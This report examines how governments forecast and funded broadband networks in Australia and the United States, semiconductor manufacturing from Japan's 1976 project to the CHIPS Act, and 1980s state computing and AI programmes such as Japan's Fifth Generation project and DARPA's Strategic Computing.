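The panel's best argument for copper was that Australia could install fibre later if people wanted it. The panel assumed that fibre cost about four times as much as copper, and that 20% of the cost of fibre would already be paid when an upgrade began. On these assumptions, and at the 7% discount rate usual in Australian appraisals, installing copper and then fibre is cheaper than installing fibre immediately if the upgrade is at least a year away.

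The cost ratio turned out to be less favourable. NBN Co later reported that fibre to existing homes cost about twice as much per home as fibre to the node. The comparison is rough because the panel's ratio is for homes that the network passes, while NBN Co's is for homes it connects. At a ratio of two, copper is cheaper only if the upgrade is at least seven years away, or twelve at a discount rate of 4%.

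NBN Co connected most of its copper homes between 2015 and 2020, and it began planning to replace the copper in the year the government declared the network complete. In September 2026 it expected to offer fibre by December 2030 to more than 99% of the roughly 600,000 homes and businesses still in the copper upgrade programme, according to Telecompaper's *NBN Co raises full-fibre target to more than 99%*. Its earlier forecast was 95%. Most homes will therefore have waited between five and twelve years for fibre. Building with copper first cost roughly the same as building with fibre from the start. Copper was also more expensive to maintain, by about A$1 billion in the panel's estimates, but many customers got faster connections sooner.

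Supporters of the original plan see the upgrades as proof that they were right, as in Independent Australia's *NBN's success vindicates original vision*. Leigh blames the Coalition for the delay. But the upgrades alone don't show that starting with copper was a mistake, because a government that uses copper as a first step expects to replace it. The cost is stronger evidence against the Coalition, since it was about 70% more than the Coalition promised at the election.

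Australia's broadband network started slowly under Labor because of poor execution, which helped the Coalition argue for a change. The 2013 switch ended support for the fibre plan before anyone could test its cost. The Coalition then underestimated the cost of using old networks, but its view of demand was closer to the truth than its critics expected.

### The American rural auction

The United States pays private companies to build networks where they would otherwise lose money. In late 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, auctioned subsidies through its Rural Digital Opportunity Fund. Companies bid to serve areas without good broadband, and the one asking for the least subsidy generally won. The winners were due to receive $9.2 billion over ten years.

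This kind of auction tends to select the company that is most optimistic about its own costs. The FCC could have guarded against this by examining bidders' plans closely before the auction, but it accepted short applications and left the detailed review until afterward. In August 2022 it rejected LTD Broadband, the largest winner, and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, because they had not shown that they could deliver what they promised (FCC 2022). LTD had won $1.32 billion and Starlink $886 million. Roughly a third of the winners eventually defaulted, according to Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*.

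Some of the areas where winning bidders defaulted were excluded from the next federal programme's bidding, so their residents have had to wait for another round.

### The 2021 programme and technology neutrality

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme in November 2021 and gave it $42.45 billion. States choose which companies receive the money, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, approves the states' plans. The NTIA's 2022 rules gave priority to fibre. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed that preference because, its notice said, it had "relegated other capable technologies" to "a third-tier status" (quoted in *NTIA Restructures BEAD Program with Major Broadband Funding Changes*).

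The new policy is called technology neutrality. The government specifies a service, here at least 100 Mbps for downloads and 20 Mbps for uploads, and lets companies compete to provide it by any means. Joskow and Pindyck had recommended much the same for synthetic fuels. Officials need not guess which technology will be cheapest, but they still have to forecast how much speed people will need, because the lowest bidder will provide the required speed and little more. If needs grow well beyond 100 Mbps, the owner of a fibre line can upgrade it cheaply, while a satellite operator has to launch more satellites. Preferring fibre protects against that growth but costs more per home.

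By late August 2026 NTIA had approved all 56 state and territory plans for the BEAD broadband program. Neenan (2026), in *With all BEAD Plans Approved*, counted 3.79 million locations at a cost of $18.19 billion, or about $4,800 each. Fibre will serve 63% of them and satellites 22%. In *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026), NTIA credits reforms to the program with saving $21 billion.

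That figure overstates what neutrality achieved, because it is measured against the sum Congress set aside, not against what the fibre plans would have cost. In Illinois, for example, new coverage maps showed that many satellite locations already had service or were wrongly classified. Hawaii is better evidence, because its network will reach the same locations for $31 million instead of a planned $95 million, although the service may differ. The programme has also missed about 900,000 eligible locations, which would cost an extra $5.3 billion, according to the consultancy Vernonburg Group (Neenan, 2026, *Vernonburg Estimates 900K Remaining BEAD Locations, $5.3 Billion in Extra Deployment Costs*).

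The programme connected its first location on 14 May 2026, 1,641 days after the law was signed (Free State Foundation, *Revised BEAD Program Connects its First Location*, 2026). About 1,300 of those days had passed before the rules changed, so the change of government cannot explain most of the wait, though it did add to it. Michigan had already collected 392 applications when NTIA made every state cancel its provisional awards and start again. The rest of the delay came from the programme's design, which required new maps, state plans and several rounds of federal approval before anyone could build.

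Meanwhile, private companies kept building networks. An analysis by ACLP, a policy institute at New York Law School, found that in 69% of the programme's project areas, networks had reached 20% of locations by October 2026. A subsidy that arrives after five years will pay to connect some homes that companies would have served anyway.

### Forecasts about low-orbit satellites

Australia's 2009 plan relied on traditional high-orbit satellites, and NBN Co launched two, in 2015 and 2016. In 2025 it agreed to replace them with Amazon's low-orbit satellites. Planners in 2009 could hardly have predicted Starlink, but a satellite lasts about 15 years, so the planners were betting that nothing much better would arrive in that time.

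In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declined to subsidize what it called Starlink's "still developing technology", socalTECH's *FCC Rejects SpaceX Bid For Rural Broadband Subsidies For Starlink* reports. Starlink had asked for support to serve 642,925 locations in 35 states, and the FCC said Starlink's speeds had fallen between late 2021 and mid-2022, according to Tech Newsday's *U.S. Rejects More Than $2 billion In Broadband Subsidies For Starlink, LTD* (2022). Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now the agency's chairman, called the technology "proven" in a statement that Converge Digest's *FCC rejects Starlink for RDOF funding* reproduces. When the FCC confirmed its decision in 2023, a dissenting commissioner objected that the agency was holding SpaceX to its 2025 targets three years early.

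Carr's forecast was the better one. By 2026 SpaceX had won about $738 million under BEAD to serve 476,000 locations, and in November it gave up the money but asked to keep the locations. Neenan (2026) reported in *Fiber ISPs, Advocates Don't Like SpaceX's BEAD Deal* that the company told state officials it already offered a service that met the requirements.

The FCC's decision still looks good in hindsight because SpaceX's network did not need the subsidy, though the FCC did not give that reason. SpaceX had asked for about $1,380 a location in the 2020 auction and $1,550 under BEAD, and in the end it accepted nothing. However, the BEAD money was meant to pay for extra capacity, and if SpaceX does not add that capacity, speeds could fall as more customers join.

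SpaceX also had financial and competitive reasons to decline the money. *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost* (Neenan, 2026) describes how states wanted financial reports and penalties for default that could have cost the company far more than it would receive. Keeping the locations also prevents federal grants from going to competitors there. States can refuse and seek new bids, but only at a cost "comparable" to SpaceX's, which few builders of ground networks could match. Critics say the agreement could leave these homes dependent on one company for up to 14 years. Neutrality, which was meant to let technologies compete, may here protect the first winner from competition.

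### What subsidized networks achieved

BEAD has connected too few homes for anyone to measure its effects, so the best evidence comes from older programmes that brought basic broadband to places without it. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) studied a Norwegian programme that reached some municipalities years before others because its budget was limited. The paper compared these municipalities over time and found that broadband raised the wages and productivity of skilled workers but worsened the prospects of unskilled workers.

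*Does state aid for broadband deployment in rural areas close the digital and economic divide?* (Briglauer, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) examines grants that the German state of Bavaria made in 2010 and 2011. It compares changes in municipalities that received aid with changes in similar ones that did not. Aid raised broadband coverage by 17 to 23 percentage points. Afterwards, more employed people lived in the aided municipalities, but the number of jobs located there did not rise. Broadband seems to have helped people stay in the countryside and work elsewhere, a smaller benefit than the local growth that politicians often promise.

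## Government support for semiconductors

The most advanced chip factory in the world keeps that position for only two or three years. Governments have still backed chip-making since the 1970s, because weapons, cars and computers depend on chips and a few companies make most of the advanced ones. To choose well, officials have to forecast which chips the world will want and which companies will be good at making them.

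### How a chip factory pays

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries up to tens of billions of tiny switches. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design chips but send the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. The largest foundry company is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Intel and Samsung both design and make chips. Chips are made in plants called fabs, where machines build circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Other plants cut the wafers into chips and package them, which means connecting the chips to one another and to the rest of the device.

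Logic chips do calculations and memory chips store data. Memory chips of the same type are nearly interchangeable, so buyers choose by price and prices swing widely. Engineers design a logic chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redesigning and retesting it. Customers therefore choose a manufacturer years ahead and rarely switch.

Every two or three years, manufacturers bring in a new process that fits more transistors into the same area. Names such as "3 nm" and "2 nm" identify generations and no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. The newest generations are called the leading edge, and a fab built for them is profitable only if it opens nearly on time and nearly full. If a fab has $12 billion of equipment, written off over five years, and can process 240,000 wafers a year, the equipment costs $2.4 billion a year. That is $10,000 a wafer when the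 fab is full and $20,000 when it is half empty. A company with the newest process can charge enough to cover the cost of its equipment, but one that arrives three years late has to compete with rivals who have already written off most of their machines.

Old fabs can earn money for decades making simple chips for cars and appliances, but a government that wants leading-edge chips is betting on a product that soon goes out of date.

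### Japan's memory chips and Taiwan's foundry

In 1976 Japan's trade ministry and five electronics companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) began a four-year project to learn how to make much denser chips. They feared that IBM, the dominant computer maker, was about to build computers around memory chips far larger than any Japanese company could make. The project cost about ¥70 billion. The government lent roughly 40% of that, with repayment depending on profits. Researchers from rival companies shared a laboratory, although the companies did most of the work on their own premises.

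The project's planners were right in their central forecast that computers would need huge quantities of dense memory. They did not have to guess which circuit design would win, because every manufacturer would need finer printing and purer silicon. By the late 1980s Japanese companies had about half of world chip sales, though it is hard to say how much of this the project caused, since the same companies were also investing heavily on their own. Japan's share had fallen to about a tenth by 2019, after the most valuable business moved from memory to logic and South Korean companies undercut Japan in memory.

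Taiwan began with an old chipmaking process, which a government research institute licensed in 1976 from RCA, an American company that was leaving the chip business. The institute sent engineers to the United States to learn the process. Its engineers became good at running a chip factory, though their processes were well behind those of the leading companies. In 1987 the government put up about 48% of the money for a new company, TSMC. The Dutch company Philips put up about 28% and supplied technology. Intel and Texas Instruments had declined to invest.

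TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who had worked for decades at Texas Instruments, proposed that the company make only chips designed by others. Few companies then designed chips without owning a fab, so the plan relied on a forecast that many would start once someone offered to make their chips. Chang had known engineers who wanted to start design companies but could not afford a factory. The forecast proved right on a scale he could hardly have expected, and TSMC now makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips.

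TSMC is not representative of state-backed chip companies, just as Concorde is not representative of state-backed aircraft. Britain founded the chip company Inmos with public money in 1978 and sold it six years later, before it had established a lasting position in the industry. Still, the Taiwanese government limited how much it had to get right. Its plan did not need a technical breakthrough, and Philips, which knew the industry, had checked the plan because it was risking its own money.

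### SEMATECH and the American recovery

American companies lost the world lead in chips to Japan in the mid-1980s, and most of them, including Intel, stopped making standard memory chips. Defense Department officials worried about depending on foreign suppliers for military electronics. The industry feared that a country that lost its memory-chip industry would lose its manufacturing skill, then its makers of chip-making equipment, and eventually its logic-chip industry.

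In 1987 fourteen American companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". The government paid just under half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent engineers to a joint facility in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it turned away the American subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi.

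*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examined how SEMATECH affected its members' research and considered two possible purposes for the consortium. If it committed members to research that no company would pay for alone because the benefits leaked to rivals, their total research spending should rise, which would justify a subsidy. If it let members share work that each would otherwise have done separately, their spending should fall, and companies would have had good reason to form the consortium without public money.

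One study used accounts from 71 American semiconductor companies, six of them SEMATECH members, for 1970 to 1993. It compared research spending as a share of sales, allowing for each company's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and conditions across the industry that year. Members' research spending fell by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales relative to non-members'. Members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a cut of 1.4 points, the middle of that range, came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the whole industry's research spending.

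Irwin and Klenow concluded that the sharing explanation fitted best. Their formula shows why modest cooperation could save so much. With fourteen equal members and a government that matched their dues, the common pool equaled 28% of one company's sales. Because all the members used the results, each dollar in the pool had to replace only about nine cents of each member's own research to produce a net saving of 1.4 points. On these figures, SEMATECH would still have been worth joining without the matching money, but the saving would have been only about 0.2 points.

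The finding is open to doubt because companies chose whether to join SEMATECH, and the method can only compare members with non-members. If SEMATECH pushed outsiders to spend more on research, the estimate exaggerates how much it reduced members' research spending. Non-members' research spending did rise steeply, from 7.4% of sales before 1988 to 11.3% afterwards, while members' rose from 10.5% to 11.4%. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later National Academies assessment, describes the measured effect as small and only marginally significant. The judgment on significance seems harsh, since seven of the eight main estimates are more than 2.25 standard errors from zero, but it is fair to doubt a figure that rests on six companies.

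Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales relative to those of non-members, several times what the research savings could explain. Members were probably doing better for other reasons as well, which also calls for caution.

American companies regained the world lead in the early 1990s, and some people credited SEMATECH. Its members were mostly satisfied, and Intel thought it had saved $200–300 million in return for about $17 million a year. But Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had fallen sharply, that a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and that demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, which American companies made best. They could not tell whether SEMATECH had raised productivity. The country lost most of its memory business but kept its lead in logic, so the fear that had launched the programme was at least partly mistaken.

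SEMATECH also ended better than most public programmes. It announced in 1994 that it would stop taking the government's regular subsidy after 1997. By some accounts, this followed an informal understanding from the start that the funding would end after ten years if the consortium succeeded.

### Targets for market share

Later programmes included numerical targets for the share of the world's chips, or of the chips used at home, that a country should make. Politicians used these targets to justify the spending.

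| | Target | Outcome or latest projection |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | 40% self-sufficiency | About 16%, or 6% counting only Chinese companies |
| China, 2025 | 70% self-sufficiency | About 19%, forecast in 2021 |
| European Union, 2030 | 20% of world production by value | 11.7% |
| United States, 2030 | About 20% of leading-edge logic | None in 2022, some production since late 2024 |

China set its targets in a 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*. The plan covers basic components and materials generally, but officials and foreign governments applied the targets to chips. The estimates of China's progress come from the market research firm IC Insights, which measured chips made in China as a share of chips sold there. More than half of that output came from plants owned by foreign companies such as Samsung. Even if the true share in 2025 was twice the firm's forecast, China finished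 far below its 70% target.

American export controls explain only part of the shortfall. The United States broadly restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, nearly two years after the deadline for the first target. By then China had spent large sums through a national investment fund, and some local governments had backed companies that failed. One company, which planned a fab in Wuhan costing more than ¥100 billion, closed without selling a chip. The controls did give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers, which planners had not expected in 2015.

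In 2013 Neelie Kroes, the responsible European commissioner, wanted to raise Europe's share of world chip production to about 20% by 2020. The European Union missed that target, and in 2021 the European Commission chose 20% again, now for 2030. The official text refers to "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors", a phrase vague enough to make success hard to measure. The European Chips Act, the law meant to achieve the 2030 target, took effect in September 2023.

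According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the Commission drew up the Chips Act in a hurry, without assessing its likely effects. The Commission itself projected that Europe's share of the market would grow only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, according to Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025). Annemie Turtelboom, the auditor in charge, called the target of doubling that share "essentially aspirational", because Europe would have to quadruple its capacity to meet it. Since the market is itself doubling, Europe would have to make about 2.4 times as much even to reach 11.7%.

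The Commission also had little power to bring this about. It controls about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion that the Act was supposed to mobilise, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit, and the rest has to come from national governments and companies. The largest planned project was an Intel fab in Magdeburg, for which the German government had promised about €10 billion. Intel cancelled it in July 2025, after the auditors' report, so the outcome may be lower than 11.7%.

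### The American programme

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories and a tax credit worth 25% of what companies spent on them. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in early 2024 that the country would make about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030.

Her department made its largest awards for leading-edge logic to the three companies able to produce it:

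- Intel was to receive up to $7.9 billion in grants for its plants in four states. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that ran the programme, expected Intel to mass-produce its most advanced logic chips in Arizona and Ohio.
- TSMC was to receive up to $6.6 billion for its fabs in Phoenix, Arizona.
- Samsung was to receive up to $4.7 billion, cut from a provisional $6.4 billion after it scaled back its plans in Texas.

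The department paid these grants in instalments as companies met agreed milestones. This limited the government's losses at Intel, which had received only $2.2 billion by August 2025 because its plants were late.

The Trump administration then changed the terms. Intel announced that month that the government would buy 433.3 million of its shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. The money came from $5.7 billion in grants not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make chips for the military. The government gave up its right to claw back the earlier grants or share in the projects' profits, and Intel no longer had to meet the remaining milestones to get the money.

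The government's stake in Intel gives taxpayers a share of any recovery in the company's value, which a grant would not have done. But they profit if Intel does well anywhere in the world, whether or not it finishes the fabs that Congress wanted to fund. The government takes no seat on the board, and the agreement's one safeguard for manufacturing lets it buy a further 5% of the shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%.

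The table compares the dates that companies gave when they announced their American fabs with their position in late 2026.

| Fab | First announced start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 2024 | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 2026 | Production planned for second half of 2027 |
| Intel Arizona, first new fab | 2024 | Producing since late 2025 |
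| Intel Arizona, second new fab | 2024 | Mass production planned by late 2028 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2024 | Trial runs planned for December 2026 |
| Intel Ohio, first | 2025 | Completion planned by 2031 |

Only one of the six, TSMC's first Arizona fab, opened in the year its owner had first given. TSMC said in 2023 that a shortage of skilled workers would delay it to 2025, but the company made up the time. The fab now contributes to TSMC's profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and Apple expects it to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes how long it takes to open a fab after the building is finished. TSMC finished the building for its second fab in 2025 but still has to install the equipment, get it to produce working chips consistently, and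 let each customer test its designs there.

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, had no major customer until 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips through 2033. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* reports that Samsung now plans full production in early 2027, and that writing off the equipment over five years may reduce its early earnings. *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reports that trial runs were due to begin in mid-to-late December, so the production date can soon be tested.

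Intel's Ohio project has slipped furthest. Intel announced it in January 2022, before Congress had passed the Act, and planned to open the first fab in 2025. It has since attributed the delay to financial prudence, and its chief executive left in December 2024 after large losses. By the end of 2025 it had spent more than $5 billion on a campus projected to cost $28 billion. John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, said in WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) that the former management had built capacity without commitments from customers. Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, thought the company had invested too much too soon. Tim Bubb, a local official, believed Intel had not yet ordered the equipment, which takes about two years to arrive.

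Progress at all three companies has followed their customer orders. TSMC had large customers before it built in Arizona, Samsung sped up after it found one, and Intel is still looking for enough customers to fill its Ohio site. As with Concorde, buyers' financial commitments predicted demand better than forecasts by the seller or its sponsor. The Commerce Department could have given more weight to signed orders when it decided how much to offer each company.

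Whether the United States reaches 20% by 2030 depends partly on what counts as leading-edge. TSMC's second Arizona fab will make 3 nm chips from 2027, about five years after TSMC began making them in Taiwan. In 2028, TSMC aims to start producing A14, a process three generations newer. If only the newest two generations count in 2030, the American total will depend mainly on TSMC's third Arizona fab, which is due by the end of the decade, and on Intel's new processes. The United States could still meet the target, but there is little room for another delay.

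### Whether anyone foresaw the AI boom

The Act's supporters in 2022 pointed to the shortage of cheap, simple chips that had led car makers to halt production lines in 2021, and to the risk that China would blockade or invade Taiwan. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the Act became law, and companies' demand for AI chips rose sharply from 2023.

Officials had seen that AI chips mattered strategically, because the export controls of October 2022 covered them. Forecasters had also expected the chip industry to grow. McKinsey, a consultancy, projected in 2022 that world chip sales would reach $1 trillion by 2030, with data centres among the main causes. Steady growth from 2022 to that level implied sales of about $710 billion in 2025, roughly 10% below the actual figure of about $790 billion. Few people foresaw how much of the growth would come so soon, from so few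 buyers, and from chips that almost only TSMC could make.

Forecasting chip demand was difficult even for Intel, which planned for too much and then too little within a few years despite having every reason to forecast well. Its previous management expanded for a boom in demand that went mainly to its rivals, and Tan cut the plans back in 2025. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity. It is uncertain whether an Ohio fab finished on time would have made money, since it would have needed a process that customers trusted as well as general demand for chips.

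The boom made the American programme look better than its original plan deserved. In 2020 TSMC promised to invest $12 billion in Arizona. It raised the total to $40 billion in late 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026 (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Its federal grants equal only 2.5% of that last figure. TSMC expected to invest up to $64 billion worldwide in 2026 alone, far more than Congress gave the entire industry in grants.

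The subsidy's effect is hard to separate from other causes. TSMC made its first commitment before the Act and its second soon after. By 2025 its customers were desperate for AI chips, and the president was threatening tariffs on imported ones. The tax credit matters more than the grants because it grows with a company's spending. As amended in 2025, it applied only to fabs whose construction began by the end of 2026, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab on 4 December. Some of the $265 billion would surely have gone to Taiwan without American public support, but nobody can say how much. The figures are also for promised investment, and the fifth fab has no published production date.

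The AI boom both helps and hinders governments whose targets are expressed as shares. TSMC is expanding in Taiwan as well as in the United States, so higher American output does not automatically mean a larger American share. Europe has a harder problem because it makes little advanced memory and few AI chips. The boom therefore raises world sales much more than European sales, and the projection of 11.7% for Europe's share may already be out of date. Public bodies that buy computing power for AI also pay more for hardware because chips are scarce.

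### Bets on technologies, firms and places

Governments use the same word, "semiconductors", for quite different bets.

| Programme | Mainly a bet on | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1976 | A technology | Computers would need dense memory chips |
| TSMC, 1987 | A firm | Designers would pay someone else to make their chips |
| SEMATECH, 1987 | A technology | Better manufacturing methods would help American companies |
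| China, 2015 | Domestic firms | Chinese companies could catch up within ten years |
| European Chips Act, 2023 | A location | Companies would choose to build in Europe |
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | A location | Leading companies would build in America, and find customers |
| Intel stake, 2025 | A firm | Intel would recover |

The two bets on technology required the easiest forecasts, because the research was useful to several companies whichever of them succeeded. They also left the fewest visible results, and economists still disagree about what they achieved. A bet on a firm can bring very large returns, as the one on TSMC did, but the government has to be right about the firm's management and customers as well as the market. China spread its money over many companies and still missed its targets by a wide margin. It overestimated how fast the companies could catch up, and it spent some of the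 money badly.

A bet on a location can succeed even if one company fails. The American programme has so far withstood Intel's troubles in Ohio because TSMC built more than it had planned. The European programme was more vulnerable because it relied heavily on one company's fab for leading-edge production. Companies in both programmes can change their plans, but tying grants to milestones at least reduces the cost to taxpayers when they do.

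Supporters also value domestic fabs as insurance against losing access to Taiwan, as supporters of synthetic fuel valued it as insurance against OPEC. A country's share of world wafer production is an incomplete measure of that insurance, because advanced processors also need specialised packaging, much of which is still done in Taiwan. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Until such a plant opens, a blockade of Taiwan could keep some chips made in Arizona from being finished.

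## State programmes for computing and AI in the 1980s

In the early 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain bet not only on chips but also on a new kind of computer that would reason with stored knowledge, understand speech and interpret pictures. Japan moved first, in 1982. Other governments took its plan seriously because Japan's trade ministry had run the memory chip project of 1976–80, and Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in that market. Britain announced its Alvey programme in April 1983, and the American Strategic Computing Initiative followed in October.

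These programmes rested on the forecasts that machine intelligence would matter and that a particular kind of software and hardware would achieve it within about ten years. The first forecast has held up much better than the second.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer searches for steps that lead to an answer, whereas in ordinary programming the programmer writes out the steps. For example, given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carol's grandparent.

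ICOT, the institute that ran the Fifth Generation project, stated in *Aim of the Project* that logical inference from stored knowledge would be the core operation of future computers. It therefore chose logic programming as its basic language. It planned to build, by the end of the project, a prototype that made inferences on many processors at once.

Ordinary computers ran logic programs slowly because they were designed mainly for arithmetic, while each inference required comparing patterns of symbols and following links between scattered places in memory. ICOT developed special-purpose hardware with circuits that carried out the common steps of inference directly.

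ICOT demonstrated parallel inference in 1988 and finished in 1992, after extending the final stage to four years, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised ICOT for showing that logic could guide the design of machines and software together, and for the "enormous gains" from parallel processing. Wolfgang Bibel, a specialist in automated logic, was judging technical achievements, so his report is good evidence that the machines worked but not that there was demand for them.

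ICOT also gave up automatic search, which had been part of logic programming's appeal. When several rules might apply, a logic program normally tries them in turn until one leads to an answer. That is hard to do efficiently on many processors, so in ICOT's parallel language each process committed to one rule and dropped the others. Programmers who wanted a search had to write it themselves.

The machines failed commercially. In 1993 ICOT began a two-year follow-on project that moved its language to ordinary computers. ICOT closed in March 1995.

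### The American plan and its military projects

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, published its plan, *Strategic Computing*, in October 1983. The plan's summary puts the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, but a later chapter puts it at about $500 million. Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the same title puts the total cost by 1993 at just over $1 billion. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its funding. One director feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it.

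Robert Kahn, who conceived DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, wanted to develop the general technology and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific products with dates. The published plan combined the two approaches. Under the plan, better chips would make parallel computers possible, and these would run programs for vision, speech and reasoning. Three military projects would create demand for all of it.

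The reasoning was to come from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA called them perhaps the most stunning recent advance in the field.

| | Goal in the 1983 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle, on roads | 10 km/h in 1985, 80 km/h by 1990 | 3 km/h in 1985, 20 km/h in 1987 |
| Driverless vehicle, across country | 5 km/h in 1987, 10 km/h by 1989 | 3.5–5 km/h in 1987–88 |
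| Pilot's aide | Advice to a fighter pilot in real time | One-sixth of the necessary speed in a 1988 simulation |
| Battle management | Planning aid for naval commanders | In use by 1987 |
| Speech recognition | 1,000 words in 1988, 10,000 words from any speaker in 1992 | 1,000 words in 1987, later goals met |

The vehicle's speeds come from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). Its cross-country record overstates its ability, because the team avoided routes with obstacles too small for it to detect. Even so, the vehicle completed only about 75% of its runs, and a person in a pickup truck drove the course at least twice as fast.

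DARPA deliberately set the Autonomous Land Vehicle's published milestones above the experts' forecasts. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Clinton Kelly, who promoted the project at DARPA, asked vision researchers what was realistic, found their answers too conservative and added about 20%. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

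The estimates of computing power were also unreliable. In its plan, DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10–100 billion instructions a second, but elsewhere in the plan it put the figure at 1 trillion. The most powerful conventional computers at the time managed 30–40 million. By the time the project ended, the vehicle's computers had reached only about 100 million.

Martin Marietta, the main contractor for DARPA's robotic vehicle, had to stage public demonstrations so often that it began to work only on what they required. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. The army, the intended customer, had never asked for a robotic vehicle, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

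DARPA gave two groups of companies $22 million to develop software to assist combat pilots, and the companies agreed to pay half the cost. In March 1988 Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve and replanned a mission in a simulator, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' work. The project was still on schedule, because its planners expected faster computers to make up the difference. The harder problem was that the software could not reliably recognise some enemy manoeuvres and predict what would follow. The software never reached combat aircraft.

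The battle management project succeeded because it was less technically demanding. Its programs used data already in the navy's computers, so they did not need computer vision. The developers tested the programs on live data near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, and officers told them what to change. By 1987 the system had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes.

### Why ordinary microprocessors won

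American AI researchers mostly used the programming language LISP, and several companies sold special-purpose machines to run it. DARPA planned to buy 25–40 of these a year for its contractors and to pay for faster ones. Its argument for unusual hardware was reasonable, since it expected conventional single-processor computers to become at most 20–30% faster each year, so anyone who needed much more speed would have to use many processors or specialised ones.

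Microprocessors, the single-chip processors in personal computers and workstations, became about 50% faster each year from the mid-1980s. Over a decade, speed increases about ninefold at 25% a year and 58-fold at 50%. Microprocessor makers could spread the cost of each new design over millions of chips, but a company making LISP or logic machines had only a few thousand sales to cover it. If its maker couldn't afford a redesign, a machine that was initially ten times faster than its ordinary rivals lost its lead in less than six years.

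Roland and Shiman note that DARPA bought LISP machines just as researchers were switching to workstations, though it soon changed course. Carnegie Mellon University's third self-driving vehicle relied on a laptop with an ordinary microprocessor, which the programme had not paid for.

The planners specialised in the wrong operations, though special-purpose hardware was a reasonable choice, since the chips that run modern AI are highly specialised. DARPA wanted symbolic processors for reasoning, and separate signal processors to multiply and add streams of numbers from radars or cameras. Nearly all the computation in modern AI is multiplication and addition. Google's AI chips use the arrangement that DARPA proposed for signals, a grid of simple processors that pass numbers to their neighbours.

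### Britain's Alvey programme

The Alvey programme was less of a bet on one kind of machine. It covered expert systems, software engineering, chips and better ways for people to use computers. It was to spend £350 million over five years, of which the government paid about £200 million and industry the rest. In Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, a minister described it as "pre-competitive" research, meaning work that rival companies could share before they developed their own products.

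Britain's Alvey programme aimed to make the country's computer industry more competitive. A minister told Parliament that the government had set up the Alvey committee at the industry's request (Hansard, 1983), so the case for the money came partly from companies that stood to receive it. In *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, Keliher (1987) asked why a government that favoured competition and opposed picking winners had paid rivals to collaborate on a few selected technologies. He described ministers who knew little about the technology and depended on elaborate networks of advisers.

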